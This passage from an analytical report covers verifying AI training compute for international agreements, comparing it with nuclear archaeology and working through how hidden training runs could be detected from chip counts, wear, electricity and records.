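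An unknown b causes much larger errors. For example, GPT-5 took less training compute than GPT-4.5, according to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, because OpenAI had concentrated on training a smaller model further. But GPT-4.5 scored 2.09 and GPT-5 scored 2.65, so using the same b for both in the formula would give a compute estimate for GPT-5 28 times that for GPT-4.5.

An inspector estimating the minimum compute used to train a model would do better to use the highest score anyone has achieved at each level of compute. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) fitted such boundaries to about 7,000 model versions on six benchmarks. The boundary shows roughly the least compute that any known method would need to reach a given score. Boundaries fitted to older models held for newer ones on four of the six benchmarks, with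 an error below 2 per cent, but in mathematics the boundary kept moving. The study counts only the compute used in pre-training, the initial stage in which a model learns from large amounts of text, although the scores also reflect the further training that developers now give their models. A developer with unpublished methods could also reach a score with less compute than the boundary indicates.

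### Better methods and data

Developers keep finding ways to reach the same capability with less compute. Estimates of the rate differ widely, partly because they measure different things. The last column shows how much compute would be needed to match the example model's capability a year later.

| Source | Yearly fall in compute needed | Example model after one year (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Gundlach, in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, with data and model size fixed | 1.6 times | 7.5 × 10^25 |
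| Ho and colleagues | 6 times (range 1–50) | 2 × 10^25 |
| Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* | 10 times (80 per cent range 2–50) | 1.2 × 10^25 |
| MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* | 60 times | 2 × 10^24 |

Gundlach's figure leaves out improvements in data, which may account for much of the progress. MIRI's figure tracks the most economical model to reach each level of capability, so it gives more weight to developers who are catching up. An often-cited 2024 estimate of 2.8 times a year predates most of the recent work on reasoning models.

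The rate of algorithmic progress may also depend on the size of the training run. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the measured gains between 2017 and 2023 to two changes whose benefits grow with compute: the switch to the transformer design used in today's language models, and Chinchilla's better balance between model size and training data. In its experiments, the transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. An inspector therefore cannot assume that a gain measured on small test models applies to a large one.

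The chip limit also weakens as training requires less compute. *The Closing Window* (2026) warns that dangerous models may eventually need so little compute that developers could train them on small, unmonitored clusters. If requirements fall tenfold a year, a training run that now uses every accelerator at the example site would need about 6,000 of them next year.

### Distillation, sparse models and reinforcement learning

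A developer can also train a model on another model's answers, which is called distillation. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97 per cent of BERT's capability but took only 3 per cent of the compute. Most of the computation behind a distilled model went into training the original, possibly in another country. Ho and colleagues excluded distilled models from their estimates of progress for this reason. An inspector may not know that a model was distilled, and would then accuse its owner of a large training run that never happened.

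Sparse models cause a similar error in 6ND. They use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, so N should count only those. If the example model had 10^12 parameters in total but used a twentieth of them for each token, its training would have taken 6 × 10^24 operations, not 1.2 × 10^26. The model file shows how many parameters are used per token, but an inspector who estimated N from the model's knowledge would have to guess that number.

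Reinforcement learning can make the estimate too low. The model generates many answers, a program scores them, and training adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. Generating a token takes about 2N operations, and training on it takes 6N more. If the example model generated and trained on 10^13 tokens, this would add 8 × 10^25 operations, two-thirds of the original total. A calculation based on its training text would miss all of them. Developers publish so little about this stage that Epoch AI could not work out a reliable trend for it.

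Failed experiments and abandoned models leave nothing to examine, so even a perfect reconstruction of one model's training accounts for only part of the compute a developer used. Anyone who hides a training run can also keep the resulting model secret.

If inspectors obtain the model, its parameters are in one respect a better trace than wear in the chips, because they do not fade. But anyone who has the file can copy or delete it in minutes, and no fixed law converts a model's capability into the compute used to train it. Suppose the example site's owner declares 9 × 10^25 FLOP and inspectors find the dense model with 10^12 parameters. If they knew the number of training tokens, D, they would calculate 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP and could show that the declaration was false. If they had to infer D from the model's loss, L, a 1 per cent error in L could put the estimate anywhere from 5.7 × 10^25 to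 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP, a range that includes the declared figure.

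## Combining the evidence, and how large a hidden training run could go unnoticed

No single kind of evidence could reliably show that the owner of the 100-megawatt example site had left half its computing out of a declaration. But inspectors can check whether the same declaration fits the chip counts, meter readings, wear and images together. The table compares each trace with the five conditions that irradiated graphite meets.

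| Trace | Accumulates without fading | Known starting state | One cause | Stays in place | Known law |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reactor graphite | Yes | Yes | Yes | Until dismantling | Yes |
| Metal in heavy-water reactors | Yes | Yes | Yes | Unless replaced | Yes, but some cross-sections uncertain |
| Enrichment tails | Yes | Partly: ore varies | Partly | No: easy to move or mix | Yes |
| Plastic seals | Probably | Yes: deeper plastic | Partly | No: replaceable | Only with flow rates |
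| Reprocessing waste | Decays at known rates | Yes | Partly: several histories fit | Partly: batches mix | Yes |
| Chip wear | Partly: some recovers | No: chips vary | No | No | Time under stress only |
| Wear in storage drives | Yes | Roughly | No | No | Data written only |
| Electricity records | While someone keeps them | Yes | No | Partly: several holders | Upper limit only |
| Transformer paper | Yes | Roughly | No | Yes | Temperature only |
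| Satellite images | Once taken | Yes | No | Yes: foreign archives | Capacity only |
| Chip stock | Partly: owners scrap chips | Partly | No | No | Upper limit only |
| Trained model | Yes | Unless built on another model | No | No: easy to delete | Only if training tokens known |

The AI traces have different weaknesses, so each can make up for some of the others'. An operator can swap worn chips far more easily than a 100-tonne transformer, and a state that controls its utilities' files can't tamper with images archived abroad. But every AI trace can have more than one cause, and combining traces doesn't remove that ambiguity.

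### Joining records, simulations and measurements

In *An Integrated Approach to Nuclear Archaeology*, Göttsche, Figueroa and Frank (2019) proposed combining measurements and operating records in one calculation, because measurements cannot always reconstruct a production history precisely and the records contain errors and gaps. They expected this to give more reliable estimates "at least for small nuclear programmes".

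A simulation connects the two by taking a possible history of a reactor and predicting what inspectors should find in the graphite, the waste and the accounts. Analysts then use Bayes' rule to find the histories that best fit all the findings. In *Nuclear archaeology to assess fissile-material inventories for nuclear safety and security*, Göttsche gives this approach two equally important aims: to narrow the estimate, and to fill gaps in each source and expose contradictions between them. A state that wanted to falsify its history on a large scale would have to make the false version fit every measurement in what Göttsche calls an "interlocking web of techniques".

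The alternative is to count all the fissile material that exists today. Göttsche considered this far more intrusive, because inspectors would need short-notice access to weapons depots and other military sites. But he expected nuclear archaeology methods to need at least another decade of development and testing.

An inspector of an AI data center would need a similar simulation of the site. Given a number of chips, a period of use and the local weather, the simulation would predict electricity consumption, chip wear and transformer ageing. The inspector could then look for a history of use whose predicted effects matched all the measurements.

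### Three measurements of one site

An example with invented measurements shows what this can achieve. Suppose the owner of the example site declares that 59,500 accelerators ran for 65 of the past 120 days. That is 3.87 million accelerator-days (one accelerator switched on for one day). Inspectors take three measurements.

| Measurement | What it estimates | Result | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
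| Chip count | Number of accelerators | 60,000 | 10% |
| Chip wear | Days each one ran | 100 | 25% |
| Electricity | Accelerator-days | 5.1 million | 15% |

The error for wear assumes that inspectors can measure wear to within 5 per cent, which becomes a 25 per cent error in the time estimate under the ageing formula. The electricity figure is based on a meter reading of 206 gigawatt-hours and assumes that each accelerator uses 1.68 kilowatts, including cooling.

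Multiplying the chip count by the running time gives 6.0 million accelerator-days, with an error of √(10² + 25²), or 27 per cent. Inspectors can average this with the electricity estimate, weighting each by the inverse square of its error. The result is 5.27 million accelerator-days, with an error of 0.69 million, or 13 per cent.

If the declaration were true, chance would push the count-and-wear estimate this far above it about 9 per cent of the time, the electricity estimate about 5 per cent, and the weighted average about 2 per cent. Neither estimate alone would be a good reason to accuse the owner, but together they would justify asking for an explanation. The chip count matches the declaration, so the questions should be about how long the chips ran.

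To convert accelerator-days into FLOP, inspectors also need the peak speed and the utilisation. Suppose they know that the peak speed is 10^15 operations per second and take utilisation to be 40 per cent, give or take 10 percentage points. That is an error of 25 per cent, and it affects every estimate of compute equally, whether it started from electricity or from wear. The total error is

√(13² + 25²) ≈ 28%

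The site did about 1.8 × 10^26 FLOP, with an error of about 5 × 10^25. An analyst who converted both estimates into FLOP and then averaged them as though their errors were independent would get an error of only 23 per cent. This is too low, because both estimates rely on the same guess about utilisation, and that guess would leave a 25 per cent error even if inspectors knew the number of accelerator-days exactly.

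A dishonest owner would therefore do better to lie about utilisation than about running time. If the chips ran at 40 per cent utilisation and the owner declared 20, the chip count and the wear would both fit the declaration. The site would have used about a quarter more electricity than expected, but that excess is less than two standard errors, and the owner could attribute it to dummy calculations.

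### The smallest omission that inspectors could find

Suppose a country declares that its chips did 10^28 operations in a year. About 800,000 H100s could do this at 40 per cent utilisation. Inspectors estimate the true total from physical evidence, with a standard error of 10 per cent, or 10^27 operations.

They first have to decide how large a gap should raise an alarm. If they accept a false alarm in 5 per cent of honest cases, the bell curve puts the threshold 1.645 standard errors above the declared total. A country whose true total was exactly at the threshold would escape half the time. For inspectors to catch it 95 per cent of the time, its true total would have to be another 1.645 standard errors higher:

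smallest omission = (1.645 + 1.645) × 10^27 ≈ 3.3 × 10^27 operations

This is more than six times the estimated 5 × 10^26 FLOP used to train Grok 4. If the country left out just one run of that size, the alarm would go off 13 per cent of the time, compared with 5 per cent for an honest country.

| Error in the total | Smallest omission found 95% of the time (FLOP) | Number of 5 × 10^26 runs | Chance of detecting one such run |
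|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 8.2 × 10^27 | 16 | 7% |
| 10% | 3.3 × 10^27 | 6.6 | 13% |
| 5% | 1.6 × 10^27 | 3.3 | 26% |
| 2% | 6.6 × 10^26 | 1.3 | 80% |
| 1.5% | 4.9 × 10^26 | 1.0 | 95% |

To detect one hidden run reliably, inspectors would have to know the national total to within about 1.5 per cent. That would be difficult even with graphite measurements, which have an error of about 5 per cent for a single reactor.

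Checking many sites would reduce the error only to the extent that the sites' errors were independent. About 54 sites like the example, each running for 90 days, would together do 10^28 operations. If each site's error of 28 per cent were independent, the error in the total would be 28 / √54, or 3.8 per cent, and inspectors could find an omission of about 1.3 × 10^27 operations. But if the inspectors had misjudged how efficiently the whole industry uses its chips, the error would remain at about 25 per cent however many sites they visited.

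Testing sites one at a time works better if the hidden run is all at a single site. Inspectors could detect an omission of 9 × 10^25 at the example site if they knew its compute to within 15 per cent. But with 54 sites and a 5 per cent false-alarm rate, they should expect about three false alarms per round of checks. A run of 5 × 10^26 spread evenly over all the sites would add only 5 per cent to each site's compute. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues) plans for this case, assuming that developers will be able to train large models across many small data centers with little loss of efficiency.

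### Significant quantities

Nuclear inspectors have an agreed definition of how much missing material matters, which the IAEA calls a significant quantity. It is roughly the amount from which a state might be able to make one nuclear explosive, set at 8 kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium containing 25 kilograms of uranium-235. The agency designs its inspections to detect the loss of that much, and aims to do so within about a month if a state could use the material in a weapon without further processing in a reactor or reprocessing plant.

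No estimate of a large national total could meet this standard. The 2.4 tonnes missing from the American plutonium account are 300 significant quantities. To detect one missing significant quantity among the 111.7 tonnes that the country produced or acquired, inspectors would need to know the total to within about 0.002 per cent. The IAEA instead follows material through each plant while it operates. Its inspectors regularly check accounts, take measurements, confirm the layout of facilities and keep them under surveillance (Baker 2023, *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*). For production before such monitoring began, Göttsche sets the looser aim of ruling out a militarily significant number of hidden warheads.

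Governments have not agreed on a significant quantity for compute. Baker and colleagues define large-scale use as what thousands of AI chips can do in several months. For example, 5,000 H100s at 40 per cent utilisation would do 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP in 90 days, which is 0.16 per cent of the country's 10^28. To find an omission that small, inspectors would have to know the national total to within 0.05 per cent. Baker and colleagues also suggest that a threshold of hundreds of thousands of chips may be more practical. A 90-day run on 200,000 H100s would use 6.2 × 10^26 FLOP, and to find it inspectors would need to know the national total with an error below 1.9 per cent.

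In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya asks how much hidden computing would make a difference, and whether a state would need several secret training runs to defeat a treaty meant to slow AI development. He leaves the question to other experts. Any answer would soon go out of date. The plutonium needed for a bomb changes little from year to year, but developers keep reducing the compute needed for a given capability while total compute grows, so an AI significant quantity would be a smaller share of the total each year. Baker and colleagues conclude that inspections probably can't permanently prevent a given capability from spreading. They see verification as a way to give governments time to understand the newest models and prepare defences.

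### Dividing the total between training and other work

Even an exact total would not show how a country had used its compute. Suppose inspectors confirm the 10^28 operations, and the country declares 10 per cent of them (10^27) as training, 60 per cent as inference and 30 per cent as experiments and other work. If it had labelled a training run of 5 × 10^26 operations as inference, the total would be unchanged, but the country would have done 50 per cent more training than it declared.

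*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) treats measuring the amount of computation, classifying it, and checking the details of a model or its training data as separate problems with different technical requirements. Outside evidence is weakest on classification. Harack and colleagues think that information about a country's electricity supply could help reveal undeclared data centers but would show very little about what they compute. They also doubt that even detailed power data from inside a data center could reliably identify the type of computation. The 2026 power tests did better, but they need fast recordings that few archives may have kept.

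The estimated total may depend on how inspectors classify the work. Baker and colleagues note that the same power measurements may be consistent with one number of operations if the chip was training a model and a different number if it was running inference. Inspectors might end up with a list of possible totals, one for each kind of work.

The usual proposal is to account for all of a developer's compute. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes how a developer could prove that it had not trained a model above a certain size. The developer would show that none of its verified workloads contributed to such a model, and that together those workloads used the full capacity of its data centers, leaving none for a hidden run.

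One of the accounting methods that Baker and colleagues propose uses the formula

chip-hours accounted for = declared operations / (peak operations per hour × utilisation)

Inspectors would use the highest utilisation they thought such work could reach in practice, rather than the owner's own figure. Suppose the owner of the example site declares 9 × 10^25 operations at 20 per cent utilisation. At that rate, the work would account for 97 per cent of the 129 million chip-hours available in 90 days. If inspectors believe that 40 per cent utilisation was achievable, the work accounts for only 49 per cent, and the owner has to explain the remaining chip-hours.

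This rule moves the burden of uncertain utilisation from the inspectors to the owner. It would also cast suspicion on honest owners who had used their chips inefficiently. There could be many of them, since the paper reports utilisation from below 1 per cent to around 90 per cent. The paper proposes helping such owners reach the assumed efficiency, possibly with compensation. This could work for future computing, but it can't change how efficiently chips were used in the past.

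### Why most proposals rely on records made during use

Baker's review of nuclear arms control helps explain the preference for monitoring that starts early. Baker found no known major failures in the strongest widely adopted inspection systems, but several in the weaker systems that came before them. The IAEA's early system concentrated on declared facilities and repeatedly missed undeclared ones. Governments strengthened it because Iraq had come close to building a nuclear weapon while under inspection. Every strong system grew out of a weaker one. The United States and the Soviet Union, for example, accepted inspections of intermediate-range missiles before long-range ones. Baker therefore recommends starting with an incomplete system for AI and leaving room to expand it quickly.

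Records made during use also have a statistical advantage, because inspectors can check a random sample of them in detail. If a hidden run made up 5 per cent of a country's computing and the records covered all of it, a sample of 59 equal-sized pieces of work would have a 95 per cent chance of including part of the run (1 − 0.95^59 ≈ 0.95). Finding the same run from the national total would require an estimate of that total with an error of about 1.5 per cent. The sample would expose the run only if inspectors could recognise it, which is why much of the work in the proposals goes into making records hard to fake.

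Shavit suggests that each chip occasionally save a copy of the part of the model in its memory. The owner would keep the training data, settings and intermediate versions of every model. Inspectors would check whether repeating the declared training would produce the saved copies. Shavit expects this to reveal whether a chip had taken part in a forbidden run within the past few months. Older chips without the necessary software and security features would leave no such record.

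Cankaya proposes attaching recording devices to the network connections of existing AI servers, which avoids waiting for new chips. The devices would send inspectors only digital fingerprints of the data, and the owner would keep the data itself. Inspectors could later choose fingerprints at random and require the owner to load the matching data into a secure computer at the site. That computer would repeat the calculation and report whether the calculation complied with the rules. Inspectors could recheck old records when better software became available, but the records would go back only to the day the devices were installed.

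Scher and Thiergart's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* starts with a count of existing chips. Inspectors would find the chips through declarations, data center visits or factory monitoring, then keep them under observation. Each data center would keep a register of its work and show that too few chip-hours were left over for a forbidden run. The count would establish where the chips were on the first day, but the register would reliably cover only work done from then on.

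Baker and colleagues think that inspectors might be able to confirm the locations and owners of many existing chips "retroactively". That would help to show how much computing a country could have done, but not what the chips were used for. Staff could say more about the past, as they did in South Africa. Baker and colleagues propose interviews and protection for whistleblowers, and note that 287 people were credited with contributing to GPT-4, 529 to Llama 3 and 1,254 to Gemini. But a state can restrict a secret project to a small, loyal group, and the researchers expect automation to reduce the number of people involved.

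Harack and colleagues argue that verification relies on cooperation because states have no dependable way to learn in detail what other states have computed. Satellite images and intelligence can show roughly what data centers and power supply a country has, but checking compliance with rules about particular computations requires the owner's help and suitable hardware. They think governments can't check compliance with such rules for data centers today, but could after about five years of serious work.

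If the owner has kept the right files, inspectors could apply part of these methods to an old training run. They could repeat sections of the declared training and measure how many operations it needed, which would give a much better figure than guessing from the model's test scores. But an owner hiding a second run could provide complete files for the declared run and none for the secret one. Without fingerprints or saved copies from the time, inspectors would have no list to check for missing files.

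### The case for physical evidence, and the case that totals are too coarse

Physical evidence could still help check these records. A record can be accurate and still leave out some of the chips, just as the IAEA's accounts for declared facilities in Iraq left out the secret ones. If a site's electricity use and chip count imply twice as many accelerator-days as its records contain, inspectors know something is missing. Baker and colleagues suggest checking their own power meters in a similar way, by comparing the readings with the site's cooling equipment, electrical equipment and heat.

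Physical evidence also fails for different reasons from electronic records. The same paper cites Intel's count of 55 security flaws found in 2024 in Intel and AMD features meant to protect computations and confirm what software a chip is running. One such flaw might let an attacker forge the records of every affected chip at once, but it would not change customs records, the paper inside a transformer or an old satellite image.

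Cankaya argues that aggregate figures, including total training compute and the split between training and inference, are too coarse to prevent secret AI development. Inspectors can learn little from them about whether a developer used an approved model or kept to permitted uses, which may matter more under future treaties than the number of operations. The detection calculation supports part of this argument, because a 10 per cent error in a national total could hide several of the largest training runs. The objection is weaker for a small country, where even a rough total can rule out a large run, and for a site whose owner says it was idle.

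A mismatch between physical evidence and records would also need an explanation. Cankaya warns that inspectors will destroy the agreement with false accusations if they treat every technical fault as cheating, but will make cheating safe if they dismiss every anomaly as a fault. Baker and colleagues recommend first asking for clarification, then concentrating inspections on the suspicious site. If that fails, inspectors could ask for more intrusive access or, in an extreme case, demand that the owner switch off its chips during the investigation, which would stop a run in progress but not undo an earlier one.
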